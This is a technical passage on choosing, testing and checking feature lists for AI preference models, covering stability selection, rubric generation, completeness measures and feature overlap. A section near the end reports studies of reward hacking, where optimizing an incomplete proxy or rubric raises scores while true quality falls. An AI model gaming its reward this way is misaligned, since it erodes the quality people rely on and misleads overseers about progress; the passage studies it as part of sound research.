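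Suppose two uncorrelated features have best weights of 0.25 and 0.05 without a penalty. Suppose also that moving a weight away from its best value raises the prediction error by half the square of the distance, and that c is 0.1. L1 subtracts 0.1 from each weight, stopping at zero, which leaves 0.15 and 0. L2 divides each weight by 1.2, which leaves 0.208 and 0.042. L2 keeps both features because its penalty on a tiny weight is negligible, so even a slight improvement in prediction justifies a nonzero weight. The L1 penalty shrinks only in proportion to the weight, so L1 drops a feature that improves prediction too little.

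The two penalties also differ in how they divide weight between overlapping features. Suppose readability and easy-to-understand always get the same score, so the predictions depend only on their total weight, and the best total is 0.4. The L2 penalty is proportional to 0.16 if one feature gets all the weight and to 0.08 if they share it equally, so the fit splits it evenly. The L1 penalty is proportional to 0.4 in both cases, so it doesn't favor either split.

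Two similar features are never perfect copies in real data, so L1 tends to keep whichever one fits the sample slightly better. With a different sample of comparisons, it could easily keep the other. So if L1 keeps readability and drops easy-to-understand, we learn almost nothing about which of them people care about.

Go and colleagues added their penalty to select only the most important features. Their published weights contain no zeros for either scorer, so the penalty removed no features. Cross-validation must have chosen either L2 or a weak L1 penalty.

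Cross-validation often keeps useless features because it selects for prediction accuracy, which a few useless features with small weights barely reduce. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) used measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which removed any relation between the shuffled genes and the outcome. An L1 regression with a penalty chosen by cross-validation still kept 14 of the shuffled genes.

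### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's remedy is to repeat the selection on many random halves of the data and keep the features that recur. For a preference model with 2,000 comparisons, a developer would

1. draw 1,000 comparisons at random,
2. fit an L1 regression and note which features have non-zero weights,
3. repeat this with, say, 100 different halves,
4. keep the features selected in more than a chosen share of the fits, such as 80%.

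A feature that matched the labels by luck in one half of the data will often fail to match them in another. In the gene example, at least four of the six real genes stood out clearly under this method, compared with three in a single L1 fit. When Meinshausen and Bühlmann also randomized the selection step, all six were selected before any shuffled gene. They report that the results vary little within a sensible range of cutoffs.

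The method also limits the expected number of useless features on the final list:

expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

where p is the number of candidates, q is the average number selected in each fit, and π is the cutoff. With 50 candidates, five selected per fit and a cutoff of 0.9, the limit is 25 / (0.8 × 50), or about 0.6 useless features. With only 14 candidates, it rises to 2.2, which is not much help for a list of about five. The bound is therefore more useful for a large pool of mined or generated candidates than for trimming a short list written by hand.

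*Variable selection with error control* (2011) introduces a variant that uses both halves of every random split. The same limit holds for this variant, even with a single split. The original proof assumes that all useless features are equally likely to be selected. Feature scores probably violate this assumption, because a useless feature correlated with a useful one will be selected more often than other useless features.

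Overlapping features cause trouble here too. If half of the fits keep readability and the other half keep easy-to-understand, each has a selection rate of 50%, and a cutoff of 80% removes both. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) stresses that the method's success depends on how well it ranks the features, and splitting selections between two important near-duplicates can rank both below a weaker feature that has none. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often a fit selects at least one member of a related group. A developer could also group similar features beforehand and select among one representative per group, as *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) describes.

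Instability matters less with plenty of data. Cao and colleagues fitted weights to a language model's own choices on separate parts of their 50,013 comparisons, and the weights agreed closely, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99. A developer with a few hundred comparisons shouldn't expect such close agreement.

### Selection by explicit criteria

A regression can keep a feature without showing whether it is good in other respects. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) sets three separate requirements for features. The system looks for differences in style between two language models, such as "formal" versus "friendly". GPT-4o generates the features from samples of responses. Two cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, then rank the responses in each pair on each feature.

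The requirement that a feature be well defined means that the two judges should agree. Dunlap and colleagues measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They discard features with a kappa below 0.2. If chance agreement is 50%, judges reach that threshold by agreeing on just 60% of pairs, so the cutoff removes only very vague features.

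Dunlap and colleagues also require a feature to separate the two models' responses. They score each pair +1, −1 or 0 depending on which model's response ranks higher on the feature, and discard features whose average is below 0.05. This rule makes sense for telling two models apart but would be bad for a preference model. If one model is funnier in half of the pairs and the other in the rest, humor averages 0 and is discarded, even if people always choose the funnier response. For a preference model, it would be better to count how often the two responses get different scores, in either direction.

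Finally, the features should predict which response people prefer. Dunlap and colleagues measure this with a logistic regression on held-out comparisons, but they don't use the result to filter features. They assume the features matter to users because the discovery prompt asks for useful ones.

Selecting features for differences between models improved model identification but did not measurably improve preference prediction. On Chatbot Arena comparisons of Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, ten selected features identified the model with 80% accuracy, while ten generic features that GPT-4o listed without seeing any responses achieved 72%. Both lists predicted human preferences with about 61% accuracy on 839 test comparisons.

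Pooling different kinds of prompts can also hide a useful feature. In the same data, humor raised preference on writing prompts and lowered it on technical ones, so a single regression might give it a weight near zero. Dropping humor does no harm if one set of weights is used for every prompt, but a developer who plans to fit separate weights for writing and technical prompts would want to keep it.

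*PReMISE* (2026), which builds rubrics for language-model judges, drops a criterion if the preferred response scores higher on it in too small a share of the pairs where it applies. The paper's example is length, which differs between the responses in many pairs but may favor the preferred one only about half the time.

This filter is too strict for a feature list with fitted weights. A feature on which the preferred response scores higher only 30% of the time predicts preferences well once it has a negative weight. Even a feature at 50% can be useful. Suppose people like detail but dislike padding, and long responses tend to have more of both. Length by itself may then predict nothing, but among responses with equal detail, people prefer the shorter one. The regression can capture this only if length is still on the list.

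### Choosing a small core set by information

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Auto-Rubric, which selects criteria by their wording, whereas the methods above use scores on responses. For each labelled comparison, Qwen3-32B writes criteria that explain the preference. It then judges the comparison using them, and if it picks the wrong response, it revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. This produces a large, repetitive pool of criteria.

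To shrink the pool, Xie and colleagues convert each criterion into an embedding and look for a subset with a high coding rate, a measure of how widely a set of vectors spreads out:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²m))

E contains the embeddings, m is the number of criteria, and ε is a tolerance, which they set to 0.5. If every embedding has length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an unrelated second criterion raises the rate by 0.29, adding one with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the first raises it by 0.13, and adding an exact copy doesn't change it. If the set already holds two unrelated criteria, adding a copy of either lowers the rate by 0.03, because m, which is in the denominator, increases.

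The algorithm adds whichever criterion raises the rate most and stops when further criteria barely raise it. Xie and colleagues processed the comparisons in batches of ten. The gain turned negative at the sixth batch, and the process ended after the seventh. By then, seventy comparisons had produced about 60 criteria, which the method then grouped under five headings.

The result is a fixed set of criteria that applies to every prompt, like a feature list, but has no fitted weights. A judge reads the whole set and picks a response. With these criteria, Qwen3-8B reached 80.9% on RewardBench 2, compared with 74.4% without them and 78.2% for a standard preference model of the same size trained on 26 million comparisons. The best standard model in the comparison scored 86.5%. The judge took a majority vote over ten attempts for each question, which makes it slower than a standard model. The 70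 comparisons served only to write and select the criteria, so they don't show how many a regression would need.

On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-32B scored 75.6% without criteria, 79.1% with criteria selected at random from the pool, and 82.3% with criteria selected by coding rate. About half of the gain therefore came from having any criteria from the pool, and the rest from selecting them by coding rate. Five runs of the full method, each with different comparisons, had a standard deviation of only 0.35 points, though scores with random selection may vary more.

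The coding rate doesn't use preference labels, so an unusual criterion that nobody cares about can look valuable simply because its wording is unlike the others. Two criteria with different wording can also produce nearly the same scores. Other methods split broad criteria into narrower ones and filter out the overlap. Xie and colleagues checked their five headings by measuring how each performed alone and how much accuracy fell without it:

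| Heading | Comparisons it decides | Accuracy on those | Accuracy lost if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 97.9% | 65.1% | 7.09 points |
| Comprehensive coverage | 97.2% | 65.9% | 4.78 points |
| Factual accuracy and consistency | 91.9% | 62.8% | 4.42 points |
| Strict compliance with requirements | 85.9% | 59.2% | 3.72 points |
| Narrative and context fidelity | 71.9% | 68.2% | 3.68 points |

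Narrative and context fidelity is the most accurate heading by itself, but removing it reduces performance the least. It decides fewer comparisons, and the other headings may already decide many of them correctly. Ranking the headings by individual accuracy would put it first, so how much performance drops when a heading is removed seems a better guide to which features to keep.

A developer can also save requests without shortening the list. In training with per-prompt rubrics, Yazdani and colleagues had the judge check only half of the criteria, chosen for how much their verdicts were expected to reveal about quality. The average score across four datasets stayed within 0.1 points of that from standard training, which checks every criterion. Their method also combines the verdicts with a different formula, which improved results on hard criteria and may have offset some loss from skipping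 criteria. Skipping features on a fixed list in the same way would require a combiner that can handle missing scores.

### How good can a worthless feature look?

Chance matches with the labels matter most when there are many candidate features and few comparisons. Suppose a developer screens 50 worthless features on 200 labelled comparisons. Each feature favors the preferred response with probability 0.5, and there are no ties.

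The accuracy of one candidate has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.54 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate should look about 50 + 2.25 × 3.54 = 58% accurate. If the developer also accepts features that predict in reverse, this rises to about 59%.

The same calculation gives the expected accuracy of the best worthless candidate in other cases:

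| Labelled comparisons | 10 candidates | 50 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 55.4% | 58.0% | 61.5% |
| 1,000 | 52.4% | 53.6% | 55.1% |
| 10,000 | 50.8% | 51.1% | 51.6% |

Real candidates overlap, so 50 of them offer fewer independent chances than the table assumes, but the problem remains.

Checks for agreement between judges, tied scores and similar wording don't need preference labels, so a developer can run them first. If they cut the pool from 50 candidates to 10 before the developer looks at any labels, the table's figure for the best worthless candidate falls from 58% to about 55%.

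### Separate data for selection, fitting and testing

Lucky features also distort the weights if the developer fits the weights on the same comparisons used to select the features. Suppose the worthless feature from the example is scored +1 or −1, and it favors the preferred response in 58% of the 200 comparisons. Fitted alone, it gets a weight of log(0.58 / 0.42), or 0.32. The largest effect in Sharma and colleagues' model corresponds to a weight of only about 0.24. Fitting on fresh comparisons would largely correct the mistake, because the feature would get a weight close to zero.

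Testing needs a third set that the developer used for neither step. *PReMISE* filters its criteria on the same pairs it used to discover them, so their success on those pairs is weak evidence of how they will do on others. Cao and colleagues select and refit on the same three quarters of their data but test on the remaining quarter, so their accuracy figures are fair, although the weights may be slightly too large. With around 2,200 training comparisons per dataset on average, luck should add less than 3 points even to the best of 87 worthless attributes, so sharing the data does little harm here, though it would do a lot with only 200 comparisons.

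When labels are too scarce for three sets, cross-validation can reuse them, but the features have to be selected again in each round, without the held-out part. A common mistake is to select features on all the comparisons and then cross-validate only the regression, so that every held-out part has already influenced the list. *Gene selection and classification of microarray data using random forest* shows the correct procedure with genes. It divides the data into ten parts and, for each part, ranks the genes on the other nine before predicting the held-out one.

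A developer who tries lists of 1, 3, 6, 10 and 14 features and reports the highest accuracy has also chosen the list's length partly by luck. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, studied this practice by running 124 classifier variants on gene data, including randomly shuffled versions of the data. A developer can check a feature list in the same way, by randomly swapping which response counts as preferred and then repeating the whole procedure, from selection to testing. Accuracy should be near 50%. If it is clearly higher over several repetitions, the test comparisons have influenced the selection or the fit.

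## Does the list cover what people's preferences depend on?

A list can consist entirely of useful features and still leave out something people care about. To look for such a gap, a developer can ask experts what makes a response good and check whether their answers are on the list, or test how well scores on the listed features predict what people choose. The results can differ because experts may name qualities that hardly affect people's choices, and people respond to things few experts would name, such as agreement with their own beliefs.

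### Comparing the list with what experts would name

Testing the developer's list against experts requires a reference list that the experts wrote independently. The recall of the developer's list is the share of the experts' items that also appear on it.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, measured recall for rubrics in legal due diligence, the checking of documents before a merger or a large contract. They took 20 tasks from a public collection, each with an instruction, a set of documents and an expert-written rubric. They developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it on the other four, whose rubrics have 58 to 73 criteria each. One criterion is that the executive summary gives the total contract value of $43.2 million.

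GPT-5.6 Sol proposed criteria after reading the instruction and documents, but not the expert rubric. It first proposed them freely, then by going through contract provisions, following companies and people across documents, and checking whether the analysis reflected each stated fact. A last pass restored details such as amounts and dates. The process produced 336 to 478 candidates per task, which together covered 87.6% of the expert criteria.

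Few reviewers would use a rubric with 400 criteria, so Karkehabadi and colleagues ranked the candidate criteria, without using the expert rubric. A candidate ranks near the top if its wording is similar to that of its five nearest neighbors, so ideas that recur in the pool come first. For comparison, they also picked candidates using the expert rubric, each time adding the one that covered the most expert criteria not yet covered.

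| Criteria kept | Recall, ranked without the expert rubric | Recall, picked with the expert rubric in view |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

At 60 criteria, the difference is 52.7 points, which Karkehabadi and colleagues call the coverage-selection gap. Most of what the experts wanted was in the pool, but the ranking put it too low.

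But the size of the gap depends on the ranking method, and this one seems weak. If every expert criterion covered by the pool had three matching candidates, picking 60 at random from a typical pool of 390 would also achieve about 35% recall. Ranking by recurrence favors several versions of the same idea, whereas Auto-Rubric's coding rate favors variety. A method that penalizes overlap might close much of the gap, and Karkehabadi and colleagues also suggest judging candidates jointly. Having a language model prune the pool didn't solve the problem, because it removed useful but unusual criteria.

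Karkehabadi and colleagues' results on generating candidates are probably more relevant to a fixed feature list. Each new way of searching the documents added 6 to 10 points of recall, while generating more candidates in the existing ways added at most 1.5. This suggests that changing what the language model reads, for example from single responses to labelled pairs or user complaints, would improve a feature list more than asking for 100 features instead of 20. Different methods also miss different things. On two tasks, their pool had a recall of 89.5% and a rubric from a single request had 82.9%, but the two combined reached 93.4%.

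GPT-5.6 Sol also judged which candidates matched the expert criteria, and no human checked its judgments. It may count too many of its own criteria as matches, which would inflate recall. The test covers only four tasks in one field, and most of the expert criteria concern particular documents, which the features on a fixed list never do.

A developer can still use the same approach on a small scale by asking several people who know the field to write down, separately and without seeing the candidate features, what they look for in a response. If an item is missing from the candidate pool, the developer should try a new way of searching for features. If it is in the pool but not on the final list, the selection step dropped it, perhaps correctly, since an expert's item may have little effect on what people choose.

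### Completeness

Preference accuracy measures how well a list predicts choices, but doesn't show how much better a longer list could do. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy would be striking for stock movements and very poor for the movements of planets. They propose measuring a model's completeness, the share of the possible reduction in error that it achieves:

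completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error)

For pairwise comparisons, the error is 1 minus the accuracy, and a naive guess is right half the time. The formula becomes

completeness = (list accuracy − 0.5) / (best attainable accuracy − 0.5)

A list with 66% accuracy is 80% complete if the best attainable accuracy is 70%, but only 53% complete if it is 80%.

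Sharma and colleagues' features predicted 71.3% of choices, compared with about 72% for a standard preference model. If 72% were the best attainable accuracy, their list would be 97% complete, meaning that it achieved 97% of the possible improvement over random guessing. But the test used only 1,000 comparisons, and sampling error in the 71.3% alone makes anything from 84% to over 100% plausible.

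Fudenberg and colleagues define the lowest achievable error for a fixed set of features to test whether a theory uses its inputs well. To find out whether the list is missing features, a developer has to compare predictions made from the list with the best prediction from the full text of the prompt and both responses.

### What is the best attainable accuracy?

The best attainable accuracy isn't directly observable, but one way to estimate it is from how often people agree with each other. The agreement rate between two people can be lower than the best attainable accuracy. Suppose that in every comparison, 70% of people prefer the same response. Two randomly chosen people then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always picks the more popular response predicts a single person's choice 70% of the time.

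The same 58% agreement rate could arise if everyone agreed on 16% of the comparisons and the rest were coin flips. In that case, no model could exceed 58% accuracy. An agreement rate of 58% therefore allows a ceiling anywhere from 58% to 70%, and a list with 57% accuracy could be anywhere from 35% to 88% complete. Narrowing these ranges requires several raters for each comparison.

*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences about AI-generated graphics, has five raters per comparison. On average, a rater sided with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. A model can agree with the majority more often than this, because the majority vote averages out some of the individual raters' quirks. The 74.1% figure overstates how well one rater predicts the others, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. In a 3–2 split, for example, three of the five raters side with the majority,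 which gives 60% agreement. Comparing each rater with the majority of the other four, and counting a tie as half right, gives 30%.

Dropping close votes can be even more misleading. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports that, on pairs of recordings from commercial speech systems with a clear majority vote, listeners agreed with the majority 76.4% of the time. But when the researchers randomly split the 15 listeners for each pair into two groups, the groups' majorities agreed only 53% of the time. Chance could produce much of this gap. Fifteen coin flips split 10–5 or wider about 30% of the time, and the larger side then averages 70%.

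Noisy labels can also lower a perfect model's measured accuracy. In a simulation from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise from the Bradley-Terry model changed 33.6% of the labels, so even the true reward function would match only 66.4% of them. A list with 65% accuracy on those labels would therefore be about 91% complete.

A large standard preference model is a more practical benchmark because it takes the full text as input and isn't limited to named features. But it may also miss some of what preferences depend on, so its accuracy is only a lower bound on what is attainable. Dividing the accuracy of a feature-based model by it can therefore make the feature list look more complete than it is.

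The choice of benchmark model makes a large difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CSPF*, tested several kinds of evaluator on the same comparisons from LM-Arena, where users vote between two chatbot responses. Prometheus-2, a language model that compares responses using a fixed rubric for general quality, had an accuracy of 58.3%. Its completeness depends on the benchmark as follows:

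| Benchmark | Benchmark accuracy | Completeness of Prometheus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, a standard preference model, as released | 60.4% | 80% |
| Skywork-V2, fine-tuned on LM-Arena data | 66.3% | 51% |
| CSPF, which combines the internal numbers of three reward models | 68.0% | 46% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the rubric, because the two strongest benchmarks were trained on LM-Arena comparisons and Prometheus-2 was not. Some of the rubric's shortfall may come from weighting the criteria wrongly rather than from missing criteria. When testing a feature list, a developer should fit the combiner and the benchmark to the same comparisons.

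*What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) finds across seven datasets that a short list of features extracted with a sparse autoencoder can capture most of the predictive signal that such benchmarks do. A list that people write in advance may do worse.

### Is a feature missing, or is something else wrong?

A list can have low completeness because a feature is missing, because the scorer rates the features badly, or because a weighted sum is the wrong way to combine them. A developer can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time, refitting the model, and returning to the original setup before the next change.

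Suppose the list predicts 64% of choices and the benchmark predicts 72%, so the list is 64% complete. The tests might give these results:

| Change | Kept the same | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the weighted sum with a flexible model | Features and scores | 65% |
| Replace the scores with better ones | Features and type of combiner | 66% |
| Add new features | Scorer and type of combiner | 70% |

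In this example, missing features are the main problem. The three gains add up to 9 points, one more than the gap, because the causes overlap. For example, a better scorer might capture some of a missing feature's effect through a related feature.

**Testing the formula.** Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the best possible predictions from a set of features by finding the usual outcome for each combination of values. Thirteen features scored from 1 to 10 have 10 trillion combinations, so a developer needs a method that generalizes between similar cases, such as an ensemble of decision trees. The trees can learn a score g(r) from each response's features. The preference probability is then σ(g(r1) − g(r2)), so that swapping the two responses swaps their predicted probabilities.

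A weighted sum lets strengths make up for any weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this problem in rubrics, where a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. In the CPM with GPT-3.5, a drop in factuality from 10 to 2 lowers the score by about 0.42, while four extra points for detail raise it by 0.46. Factuality is already on the list, so adding features wouldn't fix this, but capping the total score when factuality is low might.

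To test the scores, the developer can have a stronger language model, or people, rate the same features on a sample of the comparisons. If the preference model is more accurate with the new ratings, the original scores caused at least part of the problem.

Pairs of responses with nearly identical feature scores can reveal missing features when almost everyone prefers the same response. If the scores are accurate, something outside the list must explain the preference. Comparisons that the benchmark predicts correctly but the feature list does not are also worth reading.

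OpenAI describes a more automated approach, which searches for the written rubric that agrees best with a black-box reward model. Any criteria in that rubric that are missing from the feature list are candidates to add. They need checking first, because reward models also learn accidental patterns and biases from their training data.

An important feature can still fail the test if its effect reverses between types of prompts, as humor's does between writing prompts and technical questions. New features are therefore worth testing with a flexible combiner that also takes the prompt type as an input.

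All of these tests need plenty of data. If two versions of a model make different predictions on 10% of 1,000 test comparisons, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Halving that error takes 4,000 comparisons.

### How a catch-all feature hides gaps

A scorer's helpfulness rating can reflect politeness, formatting or anything else the scorer associates with a good answer. A list that includes helpfulness may therefore predict choices well even if the other features leave out much of what people's preferences depend on. In the CPM with Flan-T5, using helpfulness alone gave nearly as high a win rate as using the full list.

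A catch-all feature such as helpfulness also makes missing features harder to find. If the helpfulness score already reflects politeness, adding a politeness feature will barely improve accuracy, and a developer might conclude that politeness doesn't affect people's preferences.

The simplest check is to calculate completeness with and without a catch-all feature such as helpfulness. If completeness falls from 90% to 60% without it, the specific features miss much of what the full list captures. To find out what they miss, the developer can predict each response's helpfulness score from its other feature scores and read the responses where the prediction is furthest off. If the responses rated more helpful than predicted are mostly polite ones, politeness is a good candidate for the list.

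A catch-all feature may have a name that sounds specific. With Flan-T5 as the scorer, helpfulness had a weight of only 0.037, while "fail-to-consider-context" had 0.420, by far the largest on the list. Perhaps Flan-T5's answers to the question about context reflected overall quality instead. Any feature with an unusually large weight should get the same check.

Keeping a catch-all feature such as helpfulness in the final list can be reasonable if accuracy is all that matters. But if flattery, for example, raises the overall score by raising the helpfulness score, the developer can't remove flattery's effect.

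### One list, two datasets

Go and colleagues' list, with Flan-T5 as the scorer, had a best-of-16 win rate of 74.2% on HH-RLHF but 58.0% on SHP. The 16-point difference is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real. This could mean that the list covers what people want from an assistant but misses what Reddit users like.

However, other preference models also did worse on SHP. Go and colleagues tested reference models fine-tuned on larger collections that included the dataset being tested, and these models' win rates fell from 82.9% on HH-RLHF to 61.9% on SHP. Applying the completeness formula to win rates gives the CPM 74% of the reference model's improvement over chance on HH-RLHF and 67% on SHP. These percentages are rough, since the win rates on SHP have standard errors of 4.5 and 6 points, but they provide little evidence that the list suits SHP less well than HH-RLHF.

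The choice of scoring model could also explain part of the drop. With the same features, scoring with GPT-3.5 instead of Flan-T5 raised the win rate on SHP to 67.2%, which is higher than the reference model's, although this result comes from a single run.

The biggest problem with using the win rates to test coverage is that the SHP models learned from Reddit votes, but Claude 2 judged the responses they selected, using the same instructions as for HH-RLHF. *What's In My Human Feedback?* reports that Reddit users prefer informality. If Claude 2 prefers formal answers, a model that learned the Reddit preference perfectly could get a lower win rate than one that missed it. A better test would compare the models' accuracy on held-out Reddit votes with a benchmark's accuracy on the same votes.

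A feature list's coverage varies between datasets because people reward different things in them. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly annotators favor various traits. Politeness scores 0.14 in the MultiPref dataset and 0.15 in PRISM, but 0.01 in votes from a chatbot arena. Bold and italic text scores 0.17 in MultiPref and 0.01 in PRISM. A list without politeness would therefore miss little in the arena votes but more in the other two datasets. So a developer should measure completeness on data from the intended users.

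### Why omissions matter more under optimization

A missing feature may reduce accuracy only slightly on ordinary responses, where it often correlates with features on the list. But that correlation can break when a developer trains a language model to score highly or selects the highest-scoring of many responses. Features off the list don't count toward the score, so either method can favor responses that do worse on them and better on the listed features.

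Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about scores that omit some of what a person cares about. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for a shared resource, which limits how much of all of them is possible at once. A machine maximizes a proxy, a score that depends on fewer than L of the attributes.

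If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The person cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is their sum. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with 3 for each attribute in the proxy and 6 for each of the others. One possible path is:

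| | Attributes in the proxy | Omitted attributes | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Later | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 and 7.07 | 0 and 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy score rises throughout, while the true value rises and then falls below where it started. A developer who stopped checking after the early gains would miss the loss.

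The main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of value, the possible states that are at least that good must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to cause that loss. The proof takes the state with the highest proxy score among those that are good enough. Lowering an omitted attribute there allows a higher proxy score, so full optimization must end in a state that isn't good enough.

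These assumptions only partly fit feature lists. Detail and brevity compete because a response has limited space, but politeness takes up little of that space, so optimizing other features might not reduce it. The theorem also assumes that the proxy can keep rising with each listed attribute, while feature scores stop at 10. But its assumption that the proxy measures the listed attributes perfectly is too optimistic, because a response can fool a scorer. The theorem also covers only the result of full optimization, not how soon the losses begin.

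Training with rubrics has produced a similar pattern. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges gave a model higher rubric scores after training, but they preferred the original model's responses when comparing the two without a rubric. Ratings for how fully the responses covered the subject rose by 1.07 points, while ratings for conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

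Go and colleagues' list seems less exposed to this failure because it includes features for relevance, factuality and excessive length. But with GPT-3.5, "too-long" has a weight of only 0.016, compared with 0.235 for "enough-detail", and the token count itself has a positive weight. With so little weight, "too-long" offers little more protection under optimization than if it were left off the list.

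### The CPM's resistance to over-optimization

Go and colleagues found that a short list was less risky than a standard preference model on both HH-RLHF and SHP. Their best-of-n test used an existing preference model as the "gold" standard for true preferences. The theorem might lead readers to expect the opposite result, because a standard preference model can respond to anything in the text. The table shows how well the fitted and gold scores of the selected responses agreed in rank as n grew.

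| Fitted model | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Largest n |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPM with GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 16 |
| CPM with Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 256 |
| Standard preference model | 0.665 | 0.057 | 256 |

The Flan-T5 row is the right comparison with the standard model, because the test of the GPT-3.5 version was much milder. In that row, the CPM's advantage is still large on both datasets.

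A high rank correlation means that the gold score mostly kept rising with n. The two scores can still rise by different amounts, and the gap between them widened for every model, including the CPMs.

The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because omissions are only one of the weaknesses that selection can exploit. In this experiment, the accidental patterns that a standard model learns seem to have done more harm than the omissions from the CPM's list. The responses came from a small, 780-million-parameter model, and choosing the best of 256 can only find responses that the model already produces. Omissions could matter more in training, which can create new kinds of responses. The gold model may also omit some of what the list omits, and the experiment can't detect those shared omissions.

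A developer can test more directly how much harm an omission does. They treat the fitted score from the full list as the true preference, remove one feature, and refit the weights to choices generated from the full score. They then use the refitted score to pick the best response from larger and larger sets. If the full score of the picked responses starts to fall as the sets grow, selecting on the remaining features does not preserve the missing one. This method can only test features that somebody has already thought of.

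### Updating the list during training

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can avoid the loss by updating the proxy as the world changes. The proxy should contain the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use. As the machine improves these, further gains usually become less valuable, and an attribute left out earlier may become worth including. The guarantee holds only if the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond.

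A feature list that covers what people's preferences depend on for the original model's responses may no longer do so after training changes those responses. If the original responses are all concise, people's choices will reveal little about how much they value conciseness, and it may be left off the list. Once training has made the responses longer, many of their choices may depend on conciseness.

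Several recent rubric methods address this problem. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while keeping the rubric's original requirements. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric's defects before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves the rubric unchanged and scores a random selection of its criteria at each step. Dropout may stop a model from fitting its responses too closely to particular criteria, but it can't reward a property that no criterion covers.

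With a fixed list, a developer can pause training at intervals, collect new human comparisons of the current model's responses, and measure completeness again. Between these checks, a scorer can rate a sample of responses on features left off the final list. If scores on one of these features fall steadily, the developer has a reason to collect new comparisons early.

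## Are several features measuring the same thing?

Adding features to fill a gap in coverage often adds overlap too. Go and colleagues found that most correlations between their features on HH-RLHF were positive, which they attributed to some features addressing similar dimensions. But two features can also get similar scores for other reasons.

Some features have descriptions that mean nearly the same thing, like "easy to understand" and "easy to read, not too technical". Others differ in meaning but are correlated in real responses. For example, detailed answers are usually long. Ratings can also be correlated because of the halo effect, in which the scorer's overall impression of a response influences every rating, so a response that makes a good impression gets high scores for factuality, relevance and readability alike. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work on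 this effect in human raters going back to 1920.

The right response depends on the cause. Features with the same meaning should be merged. Features that merely tend to occur together may both be worth keeping, because people could care about one and not the other. If the cause is a halo effect, editing the list won't help much, because the scorer will bias the scores on the replacement features too.

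### Correlations and variance inflation

A developer can start with the correlation matrix, a table of the correlations between every pair of features (78 pairs for 13 features). The combiner only receives the difference between two responses' scores, so the developer should compute the correlations on those differences. Raw scores also vary with the prompt. A question about tax law may lower the readability and factuality scores of every response, which makes the two features look related even if they never favor the same response.

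Pairwise correlations may not show overlap that is spread over several features. Suppose helpfulness has a correlation of 0.55 with each of relevance, detail and factuality, and those three are uncorrelated with each other. Each correlation is only moderate, but together the three features explain 91% of the variance in helpfulness (3 × 0.55²).

The variance inflation factor (VIF) catches this. For each feature, the developer fits a linear regression that predicts its score differences from those of all the other features, and notes R², the share of variance explained. Then

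VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

The VIF is the factor by which overlap increases the variance of the feature's fitted weight. Helpfulness in this example has a VIF of about 11. With only two features, R² is the square of their correlation:

| Correlation | VIF | Standard error of the weight, multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 7.1 |

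If two features have a correlation of 0.9, a developer needs about 5.3 times as many comparisons to estimate each feature's weight as precisely as if the features were uncorrelated.

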